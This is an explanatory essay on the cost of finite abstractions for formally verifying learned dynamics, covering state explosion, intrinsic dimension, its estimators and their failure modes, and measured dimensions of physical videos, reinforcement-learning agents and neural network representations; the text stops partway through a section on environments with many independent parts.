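# Low intrinsic dimension and the cost of finite abstractions of learned dynamics

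## What are state explosion and intrinsic dimension?

Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, rather than running it many times and looking for failures. One of its main tools is model checking. The user supplies a model with finitely many states and a requirement such as "the robot never hits a wall", and a program searches every path that the model allows. If a path breaks the requirement, the program reports it as a counterexample. Otherwise, the requirement holds for the model.

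Clarke's *Model Checking* traces the technique to work by Clarke, E.A. Emerson and A.P. Sistla in the early 1980s, and to independent work by J.P. Queille and Joseph Sifakis in Grenoble. Clarke says its main disadvantage is state explosion, meaning that the number of states can grow exponentially as a system gains variables or components. He calls this inevitable in the worst case, but reports considerable progress on kinds of systems that are common in practice.

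Model checking needs a system that either has finitely many states or has a finite abstraction, according to *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012). A computer chip has finitely many states, but a car has infinitely many because its position, speed and heading vary continuously, and no program can visit them all one by one. A finite abstraction avoids this problem by modelling the system with finitely many states, each of which stands for a region, or cell, of the original state space.

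### How a finite abstraction works

Suppose the system moves in time steps, so that a rule f takes the current state x to the next state f(x), where x is a list of n numbers. The number n is the ambient dimension. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a full workflow for such systems, and its core comes down to this:

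1. Divide the state space into finitely many cells.
2. Add a transition from cell Y to cell Y′ whenever some point of Y might move into Y′ in one step. When in doubt, add it.
3. Restate the requirement in terms of cells, treating a cell as unsafe if any part of it is unsafe, and run the model checker.
4. If the check succeeds, conclude that the original system meets the requirement.

Step 4 follows from a condition in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025). If x lies in Y and f(x) lies in Y′, then the abstraction has a transition from Y to Y′. Any trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … starts in some cell, because the cells cover the state space, and each later step has a matching transition. The abstraction therefore contains a path of cells Y₀, Y₁, Y₂, … with each xₖ inside Yₖ. This property is called behavioural inclusion.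 If no path from the allowed starting cells reaches an unsafe cell, then no real trajectory from those cells reaches an unsafe state.

That makes the method sound, meaning that it never classifies an unsafe system as safe if its stated assumptions hold. Those assumptions include that the cells cover everything and that no transitions are missing.

A small example from Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer shows the whole procedure. The state is a single number between 0 and 1, each step squares it, and the cells are five equal intervals.

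| Cell | States in the cell | Where they go in one step | Transitions to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.04 | Y₁ |
| Y₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.04 to 0.16 | Y₁ |
| Y₃ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.16 to 0.36 | Y₁, Y₂ |
| Y₄ | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.36 to 0.64 | Y₂, Y₃, Y₄ |
| Y₅ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.64 to 1 | Y₄, Y₅ |

There are nine transitions. Suppose the system starts anywhere in Y₃ and the states in Y₅ are unsafe. From Y₃ the system can move only to Y₁ or Y₂, from Y₂ it can move only to Y₁, and from Y₁ it can only stay in Y₁. Checking these three cells is therefore enough to prove that the system stays safe for all time from any of the infinitely many starting points in Y₃.

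The abstraction can produce false alarms. For example, a state that starts in Y₄ must fall below 0.6 within two steps, since anything below 0.8 squares to less than 0.64 and then to less than 0.41. But the abstraction has a transition from Y₄ to itself, so it also has a path that stays in Y₄ forever, and a check of this property fails. Splitting Y₄ at 0.7 adds one cell and removes the loop, because the upper half then leads only to the lower half or below, and the lower half leads only below 0.6. Peper and colleagues describe an automated version of this repair, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which splits cells along a false counterexample until it disappears. Making an abstraction more accurate this way requires more cells, and Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer point out that an abstraction with a single cell is sound but proves nothing useful.

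Finding every transition is difficult when the dynamics are realistic. One standard method computes a box guaranteed to contain everywhere a cell's points can go, then adds a transition to every cell the box touches. The box is usually too big, so some of these transitions are spurious, which makes the abstraction less accurate but keeps it sound. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) uses one extra abstract state to represent everything outside the grid, so trajectories that leave the grid still have a counterpart in the model.

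A finite model built by placing a grid over a state space is not always sound in this sense. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) builds a finite decision model from a grid of cells with representative states, and states explicitly that this model only approximates the original system. Such approximations can have useful error bounds, but behavioural inclusion is a different and stricter property.

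### How fast the count grows

If every variable has a range of length L and every cell has width ε, a uniform grid has

(L/ε)ⁿ

cells. Ten cells per axis give 100 cells in 2 dimensions. Peper and colleagues use ten per axis for a simple vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading, which makes 1,000. In 26 dimensions the same choice gives 10²⁶ cells, and a computer that handled a billion of them per second would need about three billion years. Ten cells per axis is coarse, too. Halving the cell width multiplies the count by 2ⁿ, which for 26 variables is a factor of 67 million.

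A grid with 101 points per axis has 10,201 points in two dimensions, more than 10⁸ in four and more than 10¹² in six (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). A robot arm with six joints has at least twelve variables, a position and a velocity for each joint, so its grid would have at least 10²⁴ points. If the task includes choosing the control inputs, the number of input combinations also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

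A uniform grid is convenient, but it can use more states than necessary. On a two-variable example where an earlier uniform construction used 400 abstract states, *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) reaches a comparable or better resolution with 171 by varying cell size across the state space. Such savings help a great deal in practice, but they need not change the exponent, and Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer prove a lower bound exponential in n for state spaces that fill all n dimensions.

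Discrete variables cause state explosion too. Clarke's description of it mentions many processes and complex data structures, which are discrete. Twenty doors, each open, shut or moving, have 3²⁰ joint configurations, about 3.5 billion, and a coarser grid over the continuous variables doesn't reduce that number. When a system has both kinds of variable, as most interesting systems do, the total number of states is the product of the two counts.

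### Intrinsic dimension

The grid formula gives the number of cells needed to cover the entire box of conceivable states, but a system might occupy very little of that box. The intrinsic dimension d of a set is, informally, the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point within it. A curve has intrinsic dimension 1 whether it lies in a plane or in a thousand-dimensional space, and the surface of a ball has intrinsic dimension 2.

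The precise version counts cells. The covering number N(A, ε) of a set A is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain A. In *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011), as in much of the literature, the Minkowski or box-counting dimension is the exponent with which this number grows as the balls shrink:

d = lim (ε → 0) of log N(A, ε) / log(1/ε)

When the limit does not exist, authors take the upper limit. Some definitions, such as the one in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), use pieces of bounded diameter instead of balls, which changes the count by a constant factor but does not change the dimension. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) cites results showing that several other notions of dimension coincide with the box-counting dimension on compact spaces.

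Suppose a curve runs from one corner of a unit cube to the opposite corner, always rising along all three axes. Dividing each axis into ten equal parts splits the cube into 1,000 cells. The curve crosses each of the nine internal walls along each axis once, which makes 27 crossings, so it passes through at most 28 cells. If the cells are ten times narrower, the cube has a million of them and the curve passes through at most 298. The number of cells grows by a factor of 1,000, or 10³, for the cube and about 10, or 10¹, for the curve, and the exponents 3 and 1 are their dimensions.

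Three features of the definition matter for what follows.

The covering number depends on the scale, as *On the Estimation of Network Complexity* (2019) stresses. The dimension removes that dependence by taking the limit as the scale goes to zero, but verification uses a particular cell width. For example, the number of cells needed to cover a sheet of paper grows as it would for a two-dimensional object while the cells are much wider than the paper is thick, and as it would for a three-dimensional object once they are much thinner. A set that stays near a surface can therefore need a very different number of cells from one that lies on it, depending on how near it stays and how small the cells are.

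The dimension also doesn't reflect the constant factor in the cell count. A count that grows like C(1/ε)ᵈ has dimension d however large C is, so a long curve wound tightly through a cube can need very many cells at any practical width.

Finally, every finite set has dimension 0, no matter how many points it has, so the twenty doors' 3.5 billion configurations have dimension 0 too. A low intrinsic dimension is a good sign for continuous variables, but by itself it doesn't limit the number of configurations of discrete ones.

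### Whose dimension?

"The states of the system" can refer to at least four different sets, and the case for low dimension tends to slide between them.

The whole state space contains every state the n coordinates can describe, including states the system can never enter. The reachable set contains the states the system can enter from the allowed initial states under the allowed inputs and disturbances. An attractor is a set that trajectories approach and then do not leave. The typical states make up the region that contains nearly all the probability of the data or of the visited states.

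The squaring rule shows how the state space, reachable set, attractor and typical states differ. The state space is the interval from 0 to 1. If the system starts anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the reachable set contains that starting interval, then 0.16 to 0.36, then about 0.03 to 0.13, and so on. The attractor for these starts is the single point 0. Typical states are close to 0, with at least 996 of any thousand states logged from a run below 0.001, because the state falls below that value by the fourth step.

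Suppose the states between 0.3 and 0.35 are dangerous. Safety depends on whether the reachable set contains any of them. It does, because a run that starts at 0.57 lands in that range on its first step. Neither the attractor nor the region that holds 99.6 percent of the log contains a dangerous state.

*Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* defines dimension for probability distributions as well as for sets. A distribution's dimension is the lowest dimension of any set that holds all but a chosen small fraction of the probability. This definition can leave out states that are rare enough, but a safety proof must cover them unless the requirement tolerates a small probability of failure.

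### World models and latent spaces

Much of the interest in low dimension comes from machine learning, where systems routinely compress observations. An encoder is a learned map from observations or states to shorter vectors, and the space of those vectors is called a latent space. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. Many world models predict in a latent space.

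In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) consider a robot that moves in a plane among fixed obstacles, steered by a neural network that uses 24 distance readings. The robot's position and the readings together make 26 numbers. But because the obstacles are fixed, the position determines the readings when there is no sensor noise, so two numbers are enough. They train an encoder from 26 dimensions to 2 and build their finite abstraction in the latent space.

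Reed and colleagues use the term minimal realization for the smallest number of parameters that can exactly reconstruct the observations. An encoder that goes below that number maps states with different futures to the same latent point, which then has a set of possible successors instead of one. A sound abstraction has to include all of them. They also observe that most work on control in latent spaces has no correctness guarantees, however well it performs.

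### The argument and the objections

Few authors state the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs:

1. The states of the system occupy, or stay near, a set of intrinsic dimension d, with d much smaller than n.
2. Only that set needs cells.
3. So the cost of a finite abstraction is exponential in d, not in n.

The parts of this argument come from different sources. *Dimensional Reduction in Complex Living Systems* (2021) asserts a form of premise 1, that living systems often have far fewer dimensions than their descriptions would suggest, and researchers have measured low intrinsic dimension in various data sets and networks. Premise 2 has a precedent in work that Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer cite, where optimal control steers the system so that only part of the state space needs partitioning. The robot of Reed and colleagues comes closest to a worked example of all three steps.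 At ten cells per axis, the conclusion would replace 10²⁶ cells with about 100, times a constant that depends on the shape of the set.

One objection to premise 2 is that dangerous states may lie off the low-dimensional set. Recorded driving consists almost entirely of cars in lanes, but a safety proof is meant to cover cars leaving their lanes at speed. If the set describes normal operation, an abstraction with cells only on that set has no cell that represents the accident. This objection would hold even if someone knew the set exactly.

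The other difficulty is that, in practice, people estimate the set from samples, which doesn't prove that it contains every reachable state. Peper and colleagues face the same difficulty when they build transitions by sampling. A transition that never appears in the data may be impossible or only rare, and there is no way to tell which from the data. In their example, 10,000 samples of the three-variable vehicle give 95 percent confidence that the unobserved transitions together have less than a tenth of the total probability under uniform sampling.

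## How is intrinsic dimension measured, and what values have been found?

Researchers mostly estimate the dimension of a data set from the distances between neighbouring data points. They could in principle apply the definition directly, by counting occupied cells at smaller and smaller widths, but the number of data points limits the count. A hundred thousand video frames can occupy at most a hundred thousand cells, so the count stops growing once most frames have a cell to themselves, whatever the true dimension.

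Their methods use the fact that, when points are spread evenly over a set of dimension d, the number within a small distance r of a given point grows in proportion to rᵈ. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 16 in four dimensions.

### Two estimators

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turn this into a procedure:

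1. Take a data point and find its k nearest neighbours, at distances T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ … ≤ Tₖ.
2. For every neighbour except the farthest, compute the natural logarithm of Tₖ/Tⱼ.
3. Average these k − 1 logarithms and take the reciprocal.
4. Do the same for the other data points and average the results.

The estimate at a single point is therefore

d̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

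The estimator takes a reciprocal because the average of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) estimates 1/d. If the neighbours lie evenly inside the ball of radius Tₖ, each falls within a fraction u of that radius with probability uᵈ. The probability that log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) exceeds t is then e^(−dt), so the mean of this logarithm is 1/d. With few neighbours, the estimate of d is slightly too high on average, by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2). Dividing the sum by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes this bias.

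*Estimating the Intrinsic Dimension of Datasets by a Minimal Neighborhood Information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. It divides the distance to the second neighbour by the distance to the first. In d dimensions this ratio exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so its logarithm again averages 1/d. If the mean log ratio over the whole data set is 0.25, the estimated dimension is 4. Two neighbours span a smaller region than twenty, and the points only have to be evenly spread within that region, so TwoNN tolerates uneven density and curvature better than a method that uses twenty.

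High dimensions are hard to measure because the ratios get close to 1. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve, 1.19 in four dimensions and 1.03 in twenty-four. In twenty-four dimensions, the measurement therefore depends on differences of about 3 percent between two distances, and anything that changes the distances by a few percent will obscure those differences.

Both formulas return a number for any cloud of points, including clouds that have no single dimension. The number is usually not an integer.

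### What goes wrong

Noise is the most obvious source of error. In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) added random noise to synthetic data of known dimension, and both estimators degraded sharply and drifted towards the ambient dimension. Noisy data fill every available dimension at distances smaller than the noise. More data usually improve an estimate, but here they make it worse because they bring nearest neighbours closer together, to distances where noise dominates.

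Whether the higher figure is wrong depends on the source of the noise, which cannot be identified from the distances between data points. Camera flicker isn't part of a pendulum's state, so a verifier can ignore it. But a gust of wind moves the pendulum, so a safety proof has to include every state the gust could push it into.

An estimate of intrinsic dimension may also describe the set at a different scale from the abstraction's cells. The estimate applies at the typical distance between neighbouring points, which depends on the amount of data, while the user chooses the cell width. As a rule of thumb, the nearest neighbours among N points spread through d dimensions are about N^(−1/d) of the set's width apart. For 66,000 points in four dimensions, that is a sixteenth of the width, which is less than the tenth taken up by each cell in a grid with ten cells per axis. For the same number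 of points in twenty-four dimensions, it is over 60 percent of the width, so even a point's nearest neighbour is far away.

Curvature usually pushes estimates up. On a tightly wound curve, the estimator returns 2 or 3 instead of the correct 1 once the distances between neighbours exceed the gap between windings. Edges push estimates down, because part of the ball around a point near the edge is empty. In high dimensions, almost all of the volume is near an edge. Trimming 5 percent from each side of a cube leaves 81 percent of it in two dimensions, but only 7 percent in twenty-five.

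Closely spaced frames from a recording of a moving system can distort the estimate, because the nearest neighbours of each frame are the frames just before and after it. These two are almost equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is close to 1 and TwoNN gives a very large dimension. Levina and Bickel's method with twenty neighbours gives a dimension of about 1 for the same frames, because it measures the curve that the recording traces. Sampling frames at random from many separate runs avoids most of this error.

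The error that matters most for the argument about abstraction costs is underestimation from too little data. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, derived a limit for the correlation dimension, an older measure based on how the number of pairs of points closer than r grows with r. N points form about N²/2 pairs. To see any growth, one needs a range of distances, say from the full width of the set down to a tenth of it. If the count falls like rᵈ over that range, about N²/2 × 10⁻ᵈ pairs remain at the short end, and at least one has to remain for there to be anything to measure. So d cannot come out above roughly

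2 log₁₀ N

which is 12 for a million points. *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021), a review of such methods, gives 8 for ten thousand points and notes that the limit moves with the chosen range: someone content with a narrower range of distances can report a higher dimension.

By the same formula, an estimate can reach 24 only with at least 10¹² points. A small data set from a complicated system and a large data set from a simple one can therefore give the same estimate. Gulati and colleagues cite Eckmann and Ruelle's remark that estimates tend to stall at dimensions "like 6 or 7", which is the formula's upper limit for one to three thousand points. Such underestimates favour the low-dimensional argument, and no finite sample can rule out a higher dimension without further assumptions about the set.

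### Counting only what prediction needs

Gulati and colleagues' own method instead estimates how many numbers one has to keep from an observation X to predict another observation Y as well as X itself allows. For a video, X can be two past frames and Y the next two. They measure how well X predicts Y by mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing X provides about Y.

One network compresses X to k numbers and another compresses Y to k numbers. A third, small network scores whether a given pair of compressed vectors belongs together, and the quality of its scores gives an estimate of the mutual information that the compression preserved. As k increases, the estimate rises until k reaches the dimension, then levels off. This method recovered the true dimension of both a four-dimensional dataset and a one-dimensional example made of eight clusters. Noise lowered the information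 but didn't change where the curve levelled off. Scoring pairs by their dot product, a common shortcut, gave 5 on the four-dimensional data and a far worse overestimate on the clusters, because the extra coordinates compensated for a scoring rule that was too simple.

Training a new model for every k is expensive, so they also propose a shortcut: train once with k far too large, and look at how strongly the two sets of compressed numbers vary together in each direction. If σ₁, σ₂, … are those strengths, the effective dimension is

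(Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²

which equals 4 for four equal strengths. On pendulum videos it gave the expected 2 for a single pendulum and 4 for a double one, from as few as a hundred samples.

This is arguably the right notion for an abstraction, which has to predict where states go and can ignore the colour of the wall behind the pendulum. But it is an average in two senses. A variable that matters in one frame out of a thousand can add at most a thousandth of its bits. The formula for the effective dimension also discounts weak directions, so strengths of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 give 3.2. That is good enough for finding the main variables, but a safety proof has to keep the fourth variable if an accident depends on it.

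### How many variables are in a video?

The best-known measurements on physical systems come from Chen, Huang and colleagues in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021). They wanted a program that could determine how many variables describe an unfamiliar system from a video of it. They simulated a circle moving along a circular path, a spiral chemical wave (a reaction–diffusion system), a single pendulum and an elastic double pendulum, whose upper arm is a spring. They filmed a rigid double pendulum, a kinetic sculpture called a swing stick and a small air dancer, which is a fan-driven tube. They took videos of a lava lamp and a fire from YouTube. They scaled every frame to 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each frame contained 49,152 values.

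Chen and colleagues first train a network to compress two consecutive frames into a latent vector and predict the frames that follow. It needs two frames because one shows positions but not velocities. They then apply Levina and Bickel's estimator to the latent vectors to estimate the intrinsic dimension. (The preprint's formula omits the reciprocal, which would turn a dimension of 4 into 0.25. The reported values make sense only with the reciprocal.) A second network compresses each latent vector to as many numbers as the estimated dimension, and the paper calls these numbers neural state variables.

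Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, explain that narrowing the network until it fails gives the wrong dimension, because the reconstructions start to deteriorate before the network is as narrow as the true dimension. They studied the same nine systems again with a new network, which they trained to make its latent variables change smoothly over time. To estimate the dimension, they used a different estimator, DANCo, which uses the angles between neighbours as well as the distances. They also repeated the earlier method, using a latent vector of 64 numbers in both cases.

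The table compares the two studies. The estimates from raw images come from *Discovering Low-Dimensional State Variables from High-Dimensional Observation Data*, slides by Huang (2023), a member of the original team.

| System | True dimension | Chen and colleagues, raw images | Chen and colleagues, latent vectors | Zhang and colleagues, earlier method repeated | Zhang and colleagues, new method |
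|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 2 | 3.67 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| Reaction–diffusion | 2 | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 3.65 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 7.08 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 11.47 | 4.89 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 7.55 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 8.09 | 7.57 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 7.99 | 7.89 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
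| Flame | unknown | 20.10 | 24.70 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

These results support the low-dimensional argument. In every system with a known answer, the dimension is thousands of times smaller than 49,152, and every method gives a roughly correct estimate. The estimate of 4.7 for the double pendulum was accurate enough for the purpose of Hod Lipson, one of the team, who says in Columbia Engineering's account of the work (2022), "We thought this answer was close enough."

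It is less clear for counting cells, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. At ten cells per axis, an error of 0.7 in the dimension changes the count by a factor of 5. On the elastic pendulum, the repeated method gives 4.46 and the new one gives 6.00, so anyone who planned for 4.46 dimensions would have too few cells by a factor of about 35.

The reported spread of these estimates does not show how far they are from the true value. Zhang and colleagues report 4.46 ± 0.04 across three ways of splitting the data, but the true value is nearly forty standard deviations away. Columbia Engineering's account mentions that the program found the same number of variables at every restart, although the variables themselves differed each time. An estimator can be this consistent and still be wrong. The dimension of the double pendulum was estimated at 4.71 in one study and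 3.52 in the other, nominally by the same method, and the true value lies between them.

Chen and colleagues also ran four other estimators on the same latent vectors. The five estimates range from 3.33 to 5.00 for the double pendulum and from 2.19 to 6.33 for the circular motion, and all five fall below 6 for the elastic pendulum. Levina and Bickel's estimator did best overall, but finding that out required comparing the estimates with the known answers. To fix the number of variables, Chen and colleagues round to the nearest even integer, so 4.71 becomes 4 and 5.34 becomes 6. This is sensible for a pendulum, because every position comes with a velocity, but it relies on knowledge about pendulums that did not come from the video.

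I think the raw-image column shows the distortion from curvature clearly in the simulated systems, which have no camera noise.

Once a thin arm has moved by more than its own width, it no longer overlaps its earlier image, and the pixel distance between the two frames hardly grows as the arm swings further. Many pairs of frames are therefore about equally far apart, so the ratios move closer to 1, which raises the estimate to 3.65. The spiral wave changes smoothly across the whole image, and its estimate is 2.20 even from raw pixels.

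A dimension estimate from latent vectors can be low either because the system is simple or because the encoder lowered the dimension by discarding a variable. The encoder cannot raise the box-counting dimension if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, because the images of N small balls then fit inside N somewhat larger ones.

The estimates for the flame are 24.70, 10.39 and 8.01. At ten cells per axis, the highest estimate gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as many cells as the lowest. Zhang and colleagues credit their more precise estimates on the known systems to the smoothness of their latent variables, but they changed the network and the estimator together, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. They also report that their network reproduces the shape and orientation of the flames with some added blur, so the estimate of about 8 may describe the blurred flames rather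 than the originals.

The video has too few frames to resolve the question. It runs for 3,603 seconds at 24 frames per second, or about 86,000 frames. By the rule of thumb above, nearest neighbours are about 60 percent of the set's width apart if the dimension is 24 or 25, and about a quarter of it if the dimension is 8. Either way, the recording contains almost no information about the set at a tenth of its width, the scale a ten-cell grid needs.

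Other groups have done well on systems whose dimension is already known. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) starts with a latent space of ten numbers, builds general laws of mechanics into the training, and ends with 4 variables in use for the double pendulum and 6 for the elastic double pendulum. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, find 2 for a mass on a spring and 4 for the double pendulum. So the methods are improving on systems where the results can be checked, but anyone using the low-dimensional argument would mostly want them for systems like the flame, whose true dimension is unknown.

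Chen and colleagues' first network is close to being a world model, only without actions, and they make an interesting claim about what happens when it runs on its own predictions. In a long chain of predictions, small errors can carry the predicted frames away from anything the real system could show. Their appendix gives conditions under which this cannot happen:

1. One step of prediction from a true frame lands within ε of the set of true frames.
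2. The encoder gives every predicted frame, however late in the chain, a code that some true frame also has.

If both conditions hold, every prediction stays within ε of the true set forever. This is because a predicted frame with the same code as a true frame leads to the same next prediction as the true frame would, so condition 1 applies again. On the double pendulum, passing the predictions through four numbers made them more stable than using the larger latent vector.

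The argument depends mostly on condition 2. Chen and colleagues justify it by arguing that if the code has exactly as many numbers as the system has variables, errors have no extra dimension to grow in. Matching the dimension does rule out those errors, but a prediction can still leave the set of real states without leaving the space of codes. For example, the codes of a single pendulum that never exceeds a certain speed fill a bounded patch of the plane, and a prediction that is slightly too fast can land outside the patch while staying in the plane.

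### Trained agents

A single run of the elastic pendulum traces a curve, which has dimension 1. Chen and colleagues got a six-dimensional set because they started 1,200 runs with random angles, lengths and speeds. The choice of allowed starting conditions also determines how far the main theorem about trained agents applies to verification.

Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, study agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Such an agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state. They prove that, under certain conditions, the states it attains concentrate around a manifold of dimension at most

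2dₐ + 1

where dₐ is the number of action variables. The ambient dimension does not appear in the bound, so adding more sensors or passive parts to the description would not raise it.

The number 2dₐ + 1, where dₐ is the number of actions, comes from following the agent for a short time t and expanding its motion in powers of t. The state changes at a rate g(s) + Σ hᵢ(s)aᵢ, where g is the drift of the system when the agent does nothing and hᵢ is the direction in which action i pushes. Each action contributes two directions, hᵢ itself and one that describes how the push changes as the state moves. The drift traces a parabola, which adds one more dimension. Terms of order t³ and higher are treated as error, which is negligible if t is small. The proof sketch mentions 2dₐ + 2 once time varies, and an informal extension that also follows the agent through training reaches 2dₐ + 3, so the result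 can fairly be read as about twice the number of actions.

The theorem assumes smooth, deterministic dynamics and a policy network with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width, where the network's output becomes linear in its trainable weights. It also assumes that training takes vanishingly small steps and uses exact gradients of each action's value. The result covers only a short time, and every trajectory must start from the same fixed state. Even under these strict conditions, the states only concentrate around the manifold. The probability that a state strays from it decays exponentially with distance, so rare states can still lie far from it.

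For many robots, the bound is also too high to help. A robot arm with a motor at each of its six joints has six actions and twelve state variables, and the bound is 13. In general, a machine with a motor for every moving part has one position and one velocity per motor, so n is 2dₐ, which is already below the bound. The bound starts to help when some parts have no motor. The simulated "cheetah", a standard test in which a two-dimensional animal learns to run, has six driven joints and a body whose position and tilt no motor controls directly. It has nine positions and nine velocities, so the bound of 13 is lower than its 18 state variables. However, a 13-dimensional grid with ten cells per axis still has ten trillion cells.

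Tiwari and colleagues checked the bound on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained agents with several random seeds, sampled states from the recorded runs and applied TwoNN. In all four tasks, the estimate stayed below 2dₐ + 1 and far below the ambient dimension. The plotted values are consistent with the theorem, but TwoNN tends to underestimate dimension, which would also lower them, and the recordings cover only the states that trained agents usually visit.

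A smaller experiment shows that the low dimension is a property of the policies rather than the system. It used a chain of variables in which a single action drives the last variable, the last drives the one before it, and so on back to the first. Control theory shows that a suitable sequence of actions can steer this system from any state to any other, so its reachable set fills the whole space. In the experiment, 500,000 states were collected using 1,000 random policies from the theorem's restricted family. With 3 to 10 state variables, the estimated dimension stayed at or below 3. A disturbance that acts through the same input as the action could still move the system to any state.

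The theorem concerns one starting state and the many policies that training might produce, whereas a safety proof normally concerns one trained policy and many allowed starting states. With a single deterministic policy and a single start, the states form a curve, so no theorem is necessary. Each new start adds another set of states that runs in its own directions, and the theorem does not bound the dimension of all these sets together. For example, if the allowed starts fill any small region of the n-dimensional state space, the reachable set contains that region and therefore has dimension n initially. Smooth dynamics can later squash the region until it is very thin in some directions, and a grid of fixed width could then cover it with fewer cells, but that requires contraction, which the theorem neither assumes nor proves.

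### Images, classifiers and language models

Much of the confidence that intrinsic dimension is low comes from data sets and networks unrelated to control. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied Levina and Bickel's estimator to standard collections of photographs. ImageNet images have 150,528 values each at the usual size, but the estimated dimension was between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours the estimator used. They also found that networks learn collections of lower dimension more easily.

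Going from 150,528 dimensions to 43 is an enormous reduction for learning, but 43 is still far too many for a grid. Even the lower figure, 26, equals the ambient dimension of Reed and colleagues' robot, whose full grid was far too large to compute. In machine learning, "low-dimensional" often means a few dozen dimensions, while an exhaustive grid starts to require a lot of computation at around six or eight.

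*Intrinsic Dimension of Data Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) used TwoNN to measure the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activity in image classifiers. The dimension was orders of magnitude smaller than the layer's number of units. It rose over the early layers and fell over the later ones, and a lower value in the last hidden layer was associated with better accuracy on new images. Principal component analysis, which counts only flat directions, did not show this rise and fall, so the activity lies on curved sets.

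The rise must be in the estimate at the scale of the available neighbours, not in the strict dimension, because each layer of such a network stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and a map of that kind cannot raise the dimension. Presumably the early layers spread out differences that were too small to affect the estimate made on the pixels. An engineer who builds cells in a hidden layer has to cover the set at that scale, so the higher estimate is the relevant one for working out how many cells are needed.

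Under the strict definition, the set of internal states a language model produces from texts up to any given length has dimension 0, because there are finitely many such texts. Estimates for language models instead describe how these states are spaced at some scale. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025) found that the estimated dimension peaked in the middle of five models, at the layers whose representations first become useful for other tasks. The estimate is therefore highest at the layers that carry the most general information about the text, which is a problem for anyone hoping to verify a model there.

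Some results contradict the idea that data lie on a single smooth manifold. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined the vectors that language models assign to tokens, the words and word fragments of their input. If these vectors lay on a manifold, the number of neighbours around each token would grow with distance in a regular way. Robinson and colleagues built a statistical test for a somewhat weaker kind of regularity, and several open models failed it at many tokens. For images, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found separate pieces with different dimensions. Tiwari and colleagues applied a similar idea by replacing one layer of an agent's networks with a layer designed for data near a union of manifolds. The agent learned to control a simulated dog, which it failed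 to do with the ordinary network.

When the states lie on separate pieces of different dimension, an estimate of intrinsic dimension can be too low to predict the number of cells a cover needs, because estimators average over data points while a cover has to include every piece. Suppose 99 percent of the recorded states lie on a two-dimensional piece and 1 percent on a six-dimensional one. The mean log ratio is 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/6, or about 0.497, so TwoNN returns 2.01. At ten cells per axis, the two-dimensional piece needs about a hundred cells and the six-dimensional piece about a million.

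## Does the dimension stay low when an environment has many parts?

The pendulums and the spiral wave, whose measured dimensions are the most reliable, each consist of a single mechanism. A motorway or a warehouse contains many mechanisms, and their dimensions add up unless something links them.

### Independent parts

Suppose one part of an environment can be in any state in a set A, and another can be in any state in a set B regardless of what the first part is doing. The joint states are all the pairs. If A needs 100 cells and B needs 1,000, the pairs need 100,000, because every cell of A can occur together with every cell of B. For the cells of a grid,

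N(A × B, ε) = N(A, ε) · N(B, ε)

The dimension is the exponent in this count, and exponents add when counts multiply, so

dim(A × B) = dim A + dim B

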